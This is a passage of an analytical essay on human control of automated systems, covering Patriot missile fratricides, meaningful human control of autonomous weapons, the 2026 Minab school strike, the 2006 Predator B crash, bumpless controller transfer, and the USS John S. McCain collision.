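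Hawley emphasizes the training even more. After 1991 the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less, mostly through rote drills that qualified them to join the rota. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. US rules already required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined it, and in his experience officials considered the requirement met if somebody was sitting at the console. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Bainbridge had warned against relying on people to stay vigilant through long periods when little happens.

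The Army later taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. It also improved the software and gave battalions satellite radio, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer, operators still changed jobs before becoming proficient, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

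A veto can therefore give operators real control, but only if they have enough time and independent evidence to judge when to use it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and almost no independent evidence. The crew that shot down White may have been able to bring up useful evidence by pressing one button, but had no time to look at it.

### What "meaningful human control" might require

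Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the weapons debate in 2013. It wanted international law to require such control over each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, say the phrase succeeded partly because it is easy to understand and partly because its "constructive ambiguity" lets governments agree on it while meaning different things. The phrase also let diplomats avoid defining an autonomous weapon. The British definition required a machine to understand higher-level intent, which no existing weapon can do. The American definition covered any weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, which arguably includes landmines.

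In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed tracking and tracing as conditions for meaningful human control. These conditions don't specify what an operator has to do, and there are four main answers to that question.

| Form of control | What the person does | If nobody acts | Likely effect in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct operation | Aims and fires | No shot | The same mistake, if the crew believed the symbol |
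| Approval | Authorises each attack | No shot | Might have saved the F/A-18 |
| Veto | Can stop an attack the machine has chosen | The weapon fires | Too little time or evidence to use it |
| Limits set beforehand | Decides the permitted targets, area and period | The weapon fires within the limits | Could have kept automatic fire away from return routes |

Direct operation protects less than it seems to. A soldier aiming by hand at the object on the radar screen would still have hit the Tornado, because the mistake was in identifying the object. When a system needs approval to fire, confusion or silence leads to no shot, so requiring approval might have stopped the accidental launch at White. It would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the soldiers who fired were convinced they were under attack.

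Setting limits beforehand lets people make decisions when they have time to think, but how well the limits work depends on how accurately people predict the conditions the weapon will meet. Israel's Harpy NG can circle over an area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radars to attack. An operator who checks the area for civilians before launch knows little about who will be there eight hours later. A shorter flight or a smaller area would make the forecast more reliable.

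Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the idea that one of these forms could suit every weapon. They require that a human be able to act as a fail-safe when the weapon is about to hit the wrong target, that someone be accountable for the attack, and that a moral agent rather than a machine make the decisions that affect human life and dignity. How much human control is needed to meet these requirements depends on the weapon and where it operates. Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS defend against incoming objects such as rockets, and no government has seriously objected to their autonomy. The Harpy is more troubling because it searches for its targets, recognises little besides radars, and may fly where civilians could appear.

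Nobody can reliably predict how an autonomous weapon will behave somewhere as messy as a city at war, so Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the stricter forms of control the default. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, but only if people could still perform all three roles under the looser control.

The Patriot shows why the exceptions would have to specify the use as well as the weapon. The same procedure that destroys an incoming missile kills people if the system misclassifies an aircraft. An exception for Patriots facing a mass missile attack in skies clear of aircraft should not automatically apply over a busy air base.

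Some people doubt that human control makes weapons safer. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger and could be designed to hold fire in uncertain cases. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired partly because they thought they were about to die, whereas a machine could be designed to hold fire even at greater risk of being destroyed. But Arkin acknowledged "daunting problems" in getting machines to recognise targets, and in both Patriot shootings the machine misidentified the target first.

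### Defence against fast missiles

The hardest objection to strict human control is that some attacks leave no time for it. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre every second, so one detected 60 kilometres away arrives in about a minute. In a saturation attack of many missiles at once, people could not aim at each one and might not manage to approve each shot. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation. He also warns that operators who distrust the system too much may interfere with it.

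The Air Force's reaction to the second shooting shows the danger of too much caution. It barred Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took them out of combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

The objection is a good reason not to require manual aiming in such an attack, but not a reason to leave the automatic mode on all day. Commanders can decide in advance when to switch it on, which kinds of target it may engage, and which corridors friendly aircraft will use. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for this reason. Working IFF and shared radar data would also save time by settling many doubtful cases before the crew had to decide. Some targets also move differently from ballistic missiles.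 Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, and the users of a weapon that hunts for radars on the ground can usually choose when it attacks.

Commanders who set these limits take on much of the responsibility that would otherwise fall on the crew. That seems right, because the commanders have hours to think while the crew may have only seconds.

### The school in Minab

Human approval can also fail when people have more than seconds to decide. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American attack on Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by September, when officials involved in it described its findings in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They spoke anonymously, so much of the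 account remains provisional.

The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2017, satellite images showed a wall and separate entrances. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The outdated record went into Maven, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes, and Maven's output included the school as a recommended target for the first day.

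Maven cut the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. The targets then went through a review process that traditionally includes analysts, lawyers and commanders. The officials said some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* also reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack by itself.

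CNN's sources also said that the targeting systems had marked some records as outdated and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway to save time, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not made every feasible effort to check whether the building was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence", the Los Angeles Times reported. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

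People who approve a strike by consulting the target database will repeat any mistake in it, much as a Patriot operator who trusts the symbol repeats the computer's mistake. Unlike in the Patriot case, evidence that the Minab record was wrong had existed for years, and finding it required work rather than fast reactions. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If reviewing each one took an hour, ten people would need 100 hours each, and one person would need 25 working weeks. Central Command had cut its civilian protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the school. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

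Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This may help more than requiring another person to sign off, provided the software can access the system that holds the contradictory note.

### The rules in late 2026

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that a presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year.

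The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, but it anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would change the human's role from approving actions to supervising them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This response is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing only current systems.

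In 2019, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. The principle does not specify what an operator must do. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts working under the convention adopted by consensus a report with elements for a possible agreement, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026).

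Campaigners wanted a binding treaty next, and Human Rights Watch called for one year of negotiations in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Instead, a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

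In the meantime, existing humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that an operator may not know exactly what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when and where. This uncertainty makes the legal duties hard to fulfil.

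The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and those that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict other autonomous weapons. The Patriot is aimed at missiles and aircraft, so a ban on targeting people would not obviously cover it. Its crews' duties would therefore probably depend on restrictions that governments have yet to negotiate.

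## The 2006 Predator B crash: matching settings before control moves

The order to bring a Patriot launcher to ready was a routine preparation in one mode but fired missiles in another. A lever in an American drone's ground control station had a similar defect. On 25 April 2006, just after the pilot moved control from one console to another, the lever shut off the engine of a Predator B, a remotely piloted aircraft that US Customs and Border Protection was using to watch the Mexican border. The aircraft glided down in the dark and crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was injured. According to *Reining in the UAs* (Werfelman, 2007), this was the first crash of an unmanned aircraft that the NTSB investigated.

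### One lever, two jobs

The ground control station had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, normally flew the aircraft from the first, while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. Either console could be used to control the aircraft or the camera, so the second could replace the first if it failed.

This flexibility gave some controls two functions. A mode is a setting that changes what a control does, and each console had one mode for flying and another for the camera. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes what the condition lever did in each mode.

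| Lever position | Flying | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Widens the iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve, stopping the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, so transferring control to their console would stop the engine unless somebody remembered to move the lever first. If the designers had put the iris lock at the forward position instead, forgetting would usually have done no harm.

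The pilot began his second shift of the night at 03:00. Soon afterwards his lower screen went blank, then came back with frozen data. The station's log listed 16 such lock-ups since December, on both consoles. After two lock-ups that day, a technician had swapped the main processor cards between the consoles, and the aircraft had taken off. The NTSB later warned that a swap like this may simply move the fault to the backup.

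The pilot told the agent that he needed the other seat, and the agent left the room. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reproduces the checklist for the transfer. The first two checklist items concern the stability system and the ignition, and the pilot said he had verified both. The third required him to match the positions of the condition levers. He told investigators that he was in a hurry, did not use the checklist and did not match the levers.

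### Two minutes to restart the engine

The recorded data show how much time the crew had.

| Time after the transfer | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 s | The lever registers in the "stop" position |
| 4 s | An engine-out warning appears on a lower display |
| 18 s | The camera picture disappears |
| 51 s | A speed warning appears, and the nose pitches up and then down |
| 2 min 6 s | The station loses all data from the aircraft |
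| About 17 min | The aircraft crashes |

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. If he had been on board, he would have heard the engine stop. The head-up display at the second console showed no engine data, because a camera operator does not normally need any. The engine warning was on the lower display, among several other highlighted warnings that the system had not ranked by importance.

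An alarm also sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant that the satellite link had failed. He did not realize that the aircraft had shut down the link to save battery power because its engine had stopped.

According to the technician, the pilot then said that the second console had frozen too. The NTSB found that it was working, but the blank head-up display would have made this hard to tell. The pilot also had little experience with the lever. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which has no such lever, and 27 on the Predator B. He had not completed the training modules on handovers, and had no Predator B simulator to practise on.

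Pushing the lever forward would probably have restarted the engine. The engine could restart automatically once the propeller slowed below 1,488 revolutions per minute, if the lever was in the running range and the engine control was in automatic. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. But if he thought the console had stopped working, he had little reason to try its levers.

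Another crew had recovered from almost the same mistake 21 months earlier. In July 2004 the Coast Guard was operating an Altair, a close relative of the Predator B, when one of its two pilot consoles malfunctioned. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006), published in the same month as the Nogales crash, reports that the engine shut down as the other console came online. Observers blamed a fuel control in the wrong position. The pilot followed the restart checklist, restarted the engine and climbed back to the original altitude.

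### What the aircraft did on its own

The Nogales crew decided to switch off the ground transmitter. Without the radio link, the aircraft would start its lost-link profile, a stored route it flies by itself until someone restores contact. The pilot expected it to climb to 15,000 feet and wait.

The aircraft started the lost-link profile, but without an engine it could only descend. It would not have climbed even with a working engine. The pilot who set up the mission had entered a lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, and the software skips the initial climb if the aircraft is already above that altitude. A military radar later tracked the aircraft at 10,400 feet.

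Switching off the transmitter also removed the crew's only working means of reopening the fuel valve, which the aircraft could not reopen without a command. The aircraft had an automatic ignition system, but it needed the satellite link, which the aircraft had shut down to save power. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash* (Carrigan, Long and colleagues) calls this a single-point failure, because losing the engine also disabled a system meant to restart it. The instructor who was supposed to supervise the pilot arrived shortly after the transmitter went off and saw that the levers were in the wrong positions. By then the aircraft had dropped below the line of sight that the radio link needed.

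The aircraft had also cut power to its transponder, which reports identity and altitude to air traffic control. It was descending through airspace that other aircraft could use, and it did not appear on controllers' screens. When its signal disappeared, a controller closed the airspace from 15,000 feet to the ground.

Even with a healthy engine, the lost-link profile only gave the operators time to restore contact. The aircraft could not land without a link, so if they failed, it would circle until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route. A contractor had chosen the waypoints from satellite pictures on a website, some up to three years old, and nobody had used another method to check that the waypoints avoided populated areas.

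The NTSB asked for routes that ended in a safe place to crash. In 2012, Concannon and Worrells surveyed 39 unmanned aircraft crew members for *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System*, and all agreed that their organisations had developed such routes. Later software also gave the border agency's Predator Bs automatic take-off and landing, according to Shephard Media's *US CBP flight software includes ATLC*.

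### Which safeguard would have worked?

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB cited the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence. Carrigan and colleagues object that this focuses on the last people to make a mistake, when faulty design and poor management had made the mistake likely. Their criticism is fair as applied to the statement but less fair to the NTSB's wider work, since the NTSB's first recommendation to the border agency was to have the manufacturer change the design.

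A checklist is easy to provide, and the Altair's recovery shows that one can help. But the pilot has to open it, and this one was for a console that had frozen in flight, when a pilot is most likely to hurry.

A second person might have caught the mistake. The instructor recognised it almost at once, although he had the advantage of arriving after something had clearly gone wrong. But a technician was already with the pilot when the console froze. The agency's procedures made the technician responsible for helping with the checklist, yet he twice urged the pilot to switch consoles and did not go through the checklist with him. The NTSB recommended keeping a backup pilot, or someone equally useful, readily available, but that would help only if the second person knew what to check and had time to check it.

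A distinctive engine alarm would have sounded only after the fuel was off, but the crew would still have had about two minutes before losing the link. It would also help with engine failures unrelated to a handover. A U.S. Air Force investigation found that in 2012 an operator in the Seychelles shut down the engine of an MQ-9A, the military version of the Predator B, by moving the condition lever himself. Checking the levers before a transfer would not catch that mistake.

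An interlock that blocked the transfer until the levers matched could have prevented the Nogales shutdown. Carrigan and colleagues prefer a warning and such a lockout to relying on more training, because designers should expect operators to make mistakes. Engineers proposed an interlock of this type after the crash, but eighteen months later the NTSB still could not assess it because the agency and General Atomics had not released the details.

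Concannon and Worrells report that General Atomics changed both the software and the hardware. In their survey, 34 of the 39 crew members agreed that their aircraft had measures to prevent accidental engine shutdowns, but only 24 thought the audible warnings were adequate. Concannon worked for General Atomics, and the survey measured the crews' confidence rather than how well the measures worked. The interlock seems the best remedy for this mistake because it acts before any harm and does not depend on anyone's memory, but the alarm is still needed for everything the interlock does not cover.

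### Bumpless transfer

A milder version of the same problem occurs in factories and power stations when one automatic controller replaces another. The incoming controller may compute a different command from the outgoing one, causing a valve or motor to move suddenly during the handover. A bumpless transfer is a handover in which the command reaching the equipment does not jump.

Take a controller that heats a tank by opening a steam valve. A common design computes

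*output = gain × error + stored sum*

The error is the target temperature minus the measured one. The stored sum of past errors keeps the valve open when the tank has reached its target and the error is zero. Bernhardsson and Åström give the same basic formula in *Control System Design* and call the added term "bias or reset".

Suppose the gain is 2, the tank is 5 degrees too cold and the valve is 60% open. The error contributes 10 percentage points of that, so the other 50 must come from the stored sum. A second controller with the same gain and target now takes over. If its stored sum starts at zero, the output drops from 60% to 10% and the tank begins to cool. The controller would eventually rebuild the sum, but this would take 100 seconds if it added a tenth of the error every second and the error stayed at 5 degrees.

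To avoid the drop, the incoming controller solves the formula for the stored sum:

*stored sum = current output − gain × error = 60 − 2 × 5 = 50*

The error keeps changing and the switch may come at any moment, so the inactive controller must keep this number up to date. MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer* shows the usual arrangement, in which the inactive controller receives the active one's output as an extra input. It compares this with its own output and adjusts its stored sum to close the gap, at a speed set by the tracking gain. With a tracking gain of 1 per second, and ignoring other changes, a gap of 50 percentage points shrinks to about 18 after one second and 2.5 after three.

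The method also works when a person hands control to a machine. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes an industrial controller that calculates its stored sum from the output the operator has been using. Handing control to a person is harder, because software cannot move a lever that has no motor. The person has to match the lever to the current setting, as the Nogales checklist required, or the software has to ignore the lever until they do.

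Some controllers store many numbers rather than one, so there is no simple formula to reverse. *$\mathcal{H}_\infty$ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) uses one controller to get as much power as possible from the wind and another to deliver a requested amount. When the wind changes and control must pass between them, the method searches for the incoming controller's starting state whose calculated past inputs and outputs best match the turbine's actual ones. Such methods usually need a precise model of the equipment, according to *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024), although some use past measurements instead.

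A human pilot has no stored sum to adjust, so the timing of the warning matters. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) reports experiments in which people took over from an autopilot after a fault. Transfers scored 216 with a late alert and 82 with an alert at the moment of the fault, where lower scores mean smoother transfers. The best score, 26, came from timing the alert according to the aircraft's remaining capacity to manoeuvre.

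### Where matching the output is not enough

Smoothing cannot protect an on-off setting such as a fuel valve. The Predator's condition lever sent a value between 0 and 100%. The engine ran when the value was in the first third of that range, and the fuel was shut off when it was in the middle third. If the pilot's lever had been at 0% and the camera operator's at 50%, and the software had blended one value into the other over three seconds, the value would have passed 33% after about two seconds and the engine would still have stopped.

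The settings on the two consoles therefore have to match before the transfer. An interlock makes the pilot correct any mismatch first. Williams proposed a "yoked interface", a procedure that makes the receiving station's settings match those of the sending station. Copying the settings in software would be quicker, but an unmotorised lever could then stand at "stop" while the engine ran, and someone who nudged it later might shut off the fuel. With an interlock, the pilot can trust the lever's position.

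The danger with continuous controls is that a smooth switch can hide a disagreement. The three controllers below could each take over the steam valve, and all have a gain of 2.

| Incoming controller | Error it calculates | Stored sum needed | Output at the switch | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same target and sensor data | 5 | 50 | 60% | Opens the valve further |
| Target reset to the current temperature | 0 | 60 | 60% | Leaves the valve alone |
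| Sensor reads 10 degrees too high | −5 | 70 | 60% | Closes the valve |

All three transfers are bumpless, but only the first controller will warm the tank to the original target. Resetting the target is common. An engineer quoted in *What is the definition of PID bumpless transfer* estimates that 99% of the people he has encountered use the term to mean a switch to automatic control that resets the target to the current reading. This suits an operator who has just brought the tank to the right temperature by hand, but not one who was still heating it. In the third case, the tracking calculation adjusts the stored sum to compensate for the bad sensor, so nothing looks wrong until the valve starts to close.

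A designer can catch these problems by comparing the two controllers' targets and sensor readings, as well as their outputs, before the switch. Commands still waiting in the software also need checking. Williams describes a control station for the US Army's Shadow drone whose crew sent an "engine kill" command to a damaged aircraft after a landing accident. The aircraft's broken antenna could not receive the command, so it stayed in the system. When the same station took control of a second Shadow on its approach, that aircraft received the command and crashed. This could have happened even with every lever in the right place. Matching settings also does not establish who has agreed to the transfer, which became a problem aboard the destroyer USS John S. McCain.

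### When the transfer cannot wait

An interlock can be dangerous if it keeps control at a console that has failed. At Nogales the risk was small, because the autopilot was holding altitude, speed and heading, and moving one lever takes about a second. During a landing, even a short delay could matter. If the interlock depends on the first console to report its lever positions, it may also block the transfer when that console freezes, which is when the crew needs to switch. Comparing the new lever with the valve position reported by the aircraft would be more robust.

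Designers can reduce the delay by checking only the settings that could cause immediate harm and by showing the pilot which lever is wrong. They can also provide an override that requires a separate, deliberate action. For a fuel valve, the override should keep the present setting until the new pilot deliberately changes it, so that an urgent transfer does not shut down the engine.

A backup controller can run all the time in systems where even a one-second handover is too slow. *er.autopilot 1.0* (2023) describes an autonomous racing car with two controllers working in parallel. If the preferred one cannot find a solution or sends its commands too slowly, a selector switches to the simpler one and blends the steering and speed commands to avoid a jolt. The Predator could have kept flying while its pilot moved a lever, but a car at racing speed needs continuous control, so the selector does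 not wait for the two controllers' commands to match.

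## USS John S. McCain: losing track of who is steering

The crew of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain lost track of which console was steering the ship, although the steering gear was working throughout. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer turned across the bow of a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

### From the transfer to the collision

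Two sailors sat side by side at the ship's control console. The helmsman normally controlled both the rudders and the engines, but the neighbouring station, called the lee helm, could take over either. At about 05:19 the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, saw the helmsman struggling to hold course while adjusting speed. He ordered the lee helm to take the engines and leave the steering with the helmsman, but control of the steering moved to the lee helm too.

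The table follows the timeline in the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017). Shaft speeds are those ordered through the controls, in revolutions per minute (rpm). The first rudder angle comes from *Professional Mariner*.

| Time | Station steering | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | Lee helm | Steering moves from the helm, and the rudders go from 3° right to centre |
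| 05:20:47 | Lee helm | The lee helm takes the port (left) shaft, with both shafts at 87 rpm |
| 05:21:00 | Lee helm | The helmsman reports a loss of steering, with the ship heading 229° and the tanker 530 metres away |
| 05:22:04 | Lee helm | The lee helm takes the starboard (right) shaft, with the ship heading 216° |
| 05:22:07 | Lee helm | The port shaft drops to 44 rpm, while the starboard shaft stays at 87 |
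| 05:23:01 | Stern | A station at the stern takes the steering, with the ship heading about 194° |
| 05:23:16 | Helm | The helm takes it back |
| 05:23:24 | Helm | The lee helmsman matches the two shafts, with the ship heading 183° |
| 05:23:27 | Stern | The stern takes the steering again |
| 05:23:44 | Stern | 15° of right rudder has almost stopped the turn, with the ship heading 177° |
| 05:23:58 | Stern | Collision |

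The helmsman had been holding the rudders slightly to the right to counter a current. When they centred, the ship began to turn left. Miller, Rose and colleagues write in their ProPublica investigation that he moved the wheel a little each way to check that he had control. Nothing happened, so he called out a loss of steering.

The second mistake concerned the throttles. They were normally ganged, so moving one also moved the other, but transferring them to another station separated them. A supervising sailor had transferred control of only the port shaft to the lee helm when he had to stop and announce the steering failure. The starboard shaft followed more than a minute later. When the captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, the lee helmsman slowed only the port shaft, and the faster starboard propeller pushed the ship further to the left.

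According to the recorded headings, the ship turned about 12 degrees in the minute before the propeller shafts began turning at different speeds and 33 degrees in the next 80 seconds, so the rate of turn roughly doubled. Slowing down should have given the crew more time, but it made the ship turn faster towards the tanker. The captain later recalled staring at an indicator that showed the rudders centred and not understanding why the ship was turning. Displays of the propeller speeds were visible from almost anywhere on the bridge.

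The last mistake came when sailors at the stern took over the steering while their console was ordering the rudders 33 degrees to the left. The Navy blames a helmsman for taking control without checking this setting. The same kind of mismatch had stopped the Predator's engine. Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018) says that the sailors had turned the rudder that far to test it and did not centre it before changing modes. Either way, the order briefly swung the ship in the wrong direction less than half a minute before the collision.

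The tanker's master saw the destroyer turning but expected it to pass ahead. The McCain was not broadcasting its position and did not radio a warning. The master reduced engine power only 14 seconds before the impact.

The crew had 3 minutes and 19 seconds between the first transfer and the collision, about three times as long as the Patriot crew had to judge the Tornado. Pressing one button would have given the helmsman his steering back, but the crew spent that time trying to work out what was wrong.

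### Why a "more direct" mode was less safe

The McCain received its touchscreen steering system in 2016. In computer-assisted manual mode, orders from the wheel or the screens pass through a steering computer. In backup manual mode, the signal from the wheel passes through analogue circuits instead.

Sanchez had reason to distrust the computer. It raised 63 alerts in August alone, mostly about steering and mostly false. Another false alarm came at about 04:35 that morning, and a minute later he ordered backup manual mode. He told investigators that this mode gave "a more direct form of communication" between the console and the steering, according to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*. The written guidance made computer-assisted mode the normal choice, but other captains also preferred backup manual.

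He was right about the signal, but the modes also differed in how control could change hands. In computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to press a button before steering moved. In backup manual, the system continuously offered control to every other station, and any of them could take it alone. The designers allowed this so that sailors elsewhere in the ship could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

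When Sanchez chose backup manual mode, he removed software between the sailor and the rudder, including the software that stopped a neighbouring station from taking the rudder by mistake. A captain who chooses a more manual mode may not realise that he is also removing this protection. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) concludes that backup manual mode made the accidental transfer possible.

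Nobody has established exactly who transferred the steering. The NTSB thought the transfer was probably made at the lee helm, but the three sailors at the console denied touching anything that could have caused it. The system's logs showed no malfunction. The screens named the station in control, but Miller and colleagues describe the indicator as a small box of green text, only a little larger than ordinary print.

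Computer-assisted mode might not have prevented the mistake. A flustered helmsman who expected to give up the engines might have accepted a request for the steering without reading it. But having pressed something would at least have given him a clue when the wheel stopped working.

### Why nobody pressed the red button

The helm and the stern station each had a large red button, labelled as an emergency override to manual. Pressing the button gave that station control of steering, whichever station had it before. This was also the first step in the ship's procedure for a loss of steering. According to the NTSB findings reprinted by PassageMaker, pressing the button on the bridge as soon as the helmsman noticed the problem would have restored his steering and probably avoided the collision.

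The helmsman did not press the button because he thought it would send control to the stern, and many others aboard believed the same. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the ship's safety and navigation, told him to skip that step because she thought the system was already in backup manual, so pressing a button that selected manual seemed unnecessary.

The officer would have been correct about the mode a minute earlier. In backup manual mode, sailors could steer only with the wheels at the helm and the stern. The lee helm had to steer through its screen, so the accidental transfer of steering to it also changed the mode to computer-assisted.

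Accounts differ on whether anyone on the bridge ever pressed the button. Professional Mariner reports that nobody did. Miller and colleagues write that a sailor there pressed it to help the transfer along, after the stern station had already taken control. That would have taken the steering away from the stern station, and it fits the Navy's timeline, in which control returned to the helm at 05:23:16.

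### What the training and manuals left out

The helmsman had joined the Navy six months earlier and had steered the ship by himself only six times. The lee helmsman and the sailor supervising them both had come on loan from USS Antietam, a cruiser with different controls. Sanchez had signed the supervisor's qualification on the day he arrived. The petty officer responsible for training them all had received at most an hour of instruction on the system.

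To qualify, sailors did not have to show that they could transfer steering or engines between stations. The written material would not have helped them much either. Soule lists the gaps the NTSB found:

- The operating guidance had no steps for moving engine control between bridge stations.
- It did not explain how to gang the throttles or warn that a transfer would separate them.
- The technical manual did not say what the word "ganged" on the screen meant.
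- The ship's own procedures did not cover moving the steering from one bridge station to another.

Fatigue made all this worse. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and the lee helmsman said he had not slept at all that night.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Navy. It asked the Navy to use computer-assisted steering on destroyers with this system except in emergencies, write transfer procedures, explain ganging in the manuals, and require sailors to demonstrate a transfer before they qualified. It also asked the Navy to apply an established design standard to future controls, use the radio better, and adopt the rules on rest that apply to merchant crews.

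The Navy had already sent its own instructions to every destroyer, acknowledging that having so many possible control stations could lead to accidental transfers. The instructions required captains to have one sailor steer and another control the speed whenever they used the system, as Sanchez had tried to do. In 2018 the Navy also began requiring captains to certify that their crews could transfer control.

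The Navy nevertheless prosecuted Sanchez and the petty officer. It charged Sanchez with homicide but dropped that charge before he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The petty officer pleaded guilty to the same offence, partly for failing to understand a system the Navy had barely taught him. The Navy also removed several admirals, but Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone who had developed or deployed the system. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits the petty officer better than the captain, who had rejected advice from three of his officers to bring a more experienced team to the bridge.

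### A protocol for transferring control

The McCain's mistakes suggest what a safe transfer has to include. For moving the engines to the lee helm, it could work like this:

1. The lee helmsman requests the engines. The request names the function and both stations.
2. Both screens show what will move and what will stay: "both engines to lee helm, steering remains at helm". They also show any change of mode or ganging.
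3. The helmsman accepts. Until then, nothing moves.
4. Each sailor makes a small test movement and watches the equipment respond. The lee helmsman changes the shaft speed slightly, and the helmsman moves the rudder a degree or two.
5. If the helmsman does not accept within a set time, the request expires, control stays at the helm, and both stations hear a signal.

The second step would have addressed the first two mistakes, because the screens would have shown that steering control was about to move and that the throttles were about to separate. Transferring control of both shafts in one action would also have avoided the minute in which each station controlled one shaft.

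The McCain's helmsman tested the wheel and correctly found that he could not steer, but he drew the wrong conclusion, so a crew also needs to know what to do after a failed test. They should first check which station has control, because that takes only a glance and a mechanical failure takes much longer to diagnose. If the Singapore investigators are right, the stern station's test did harm because it was far too large and turned the rudder towards the danger.

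Commercial motorboats with two helms use a shorter procedure. According to a 2015 Mercury boat manual hosted by ManualsLib, the operator first puts the levers at both helms in neutral, then presses a button at the new helm twice. The first press requests control and the second completes the transfer. If the operator doesn't press again within ten seconds, the request expires and the old helm keeps control. Moving a lever before the second press also cancels the request.

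One person can make the two presses, because both happen at the receiving helm. They guard against an accidental touch but not against a disagreement. The neutral rule protects the person at the old helm, because nobody can take control of the boat while that person has it in gear. A destroyer in a busy strait can hardly put its engines in neutral for every transfer, so it needs an explicit acceptance.

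Usually, the pilot giving up the controls says so, the other pilot replies that they have them, and the first confirms.

| | Who must act | If nobody accepts |
|---|---|---|
| McCain, backup manual | One station | Control can move anyway |
| McCain, computer-assisted | Both stations | Control stays where it is |
| Motorboat | The new helm, twice, with both helms in neutral | The old helm keeps control after 10 seconds |
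| Two pilots | Both, aloud | The first pilot keeps flying |

The spoken exchange makes sure that both pilots know about the transfer, but it does not stop the aircraft from responding to the wrong pilot's inputs, as when the copilot of Flight 447 took control back without saying so. Software acceptance has the opposite weakness, because two sailors can press the right buttons without the officers behind them knowing that control has been transferred. A ship's crew could use both methods, with the helmsman announcing the transfer aloud after the screen confirms it.

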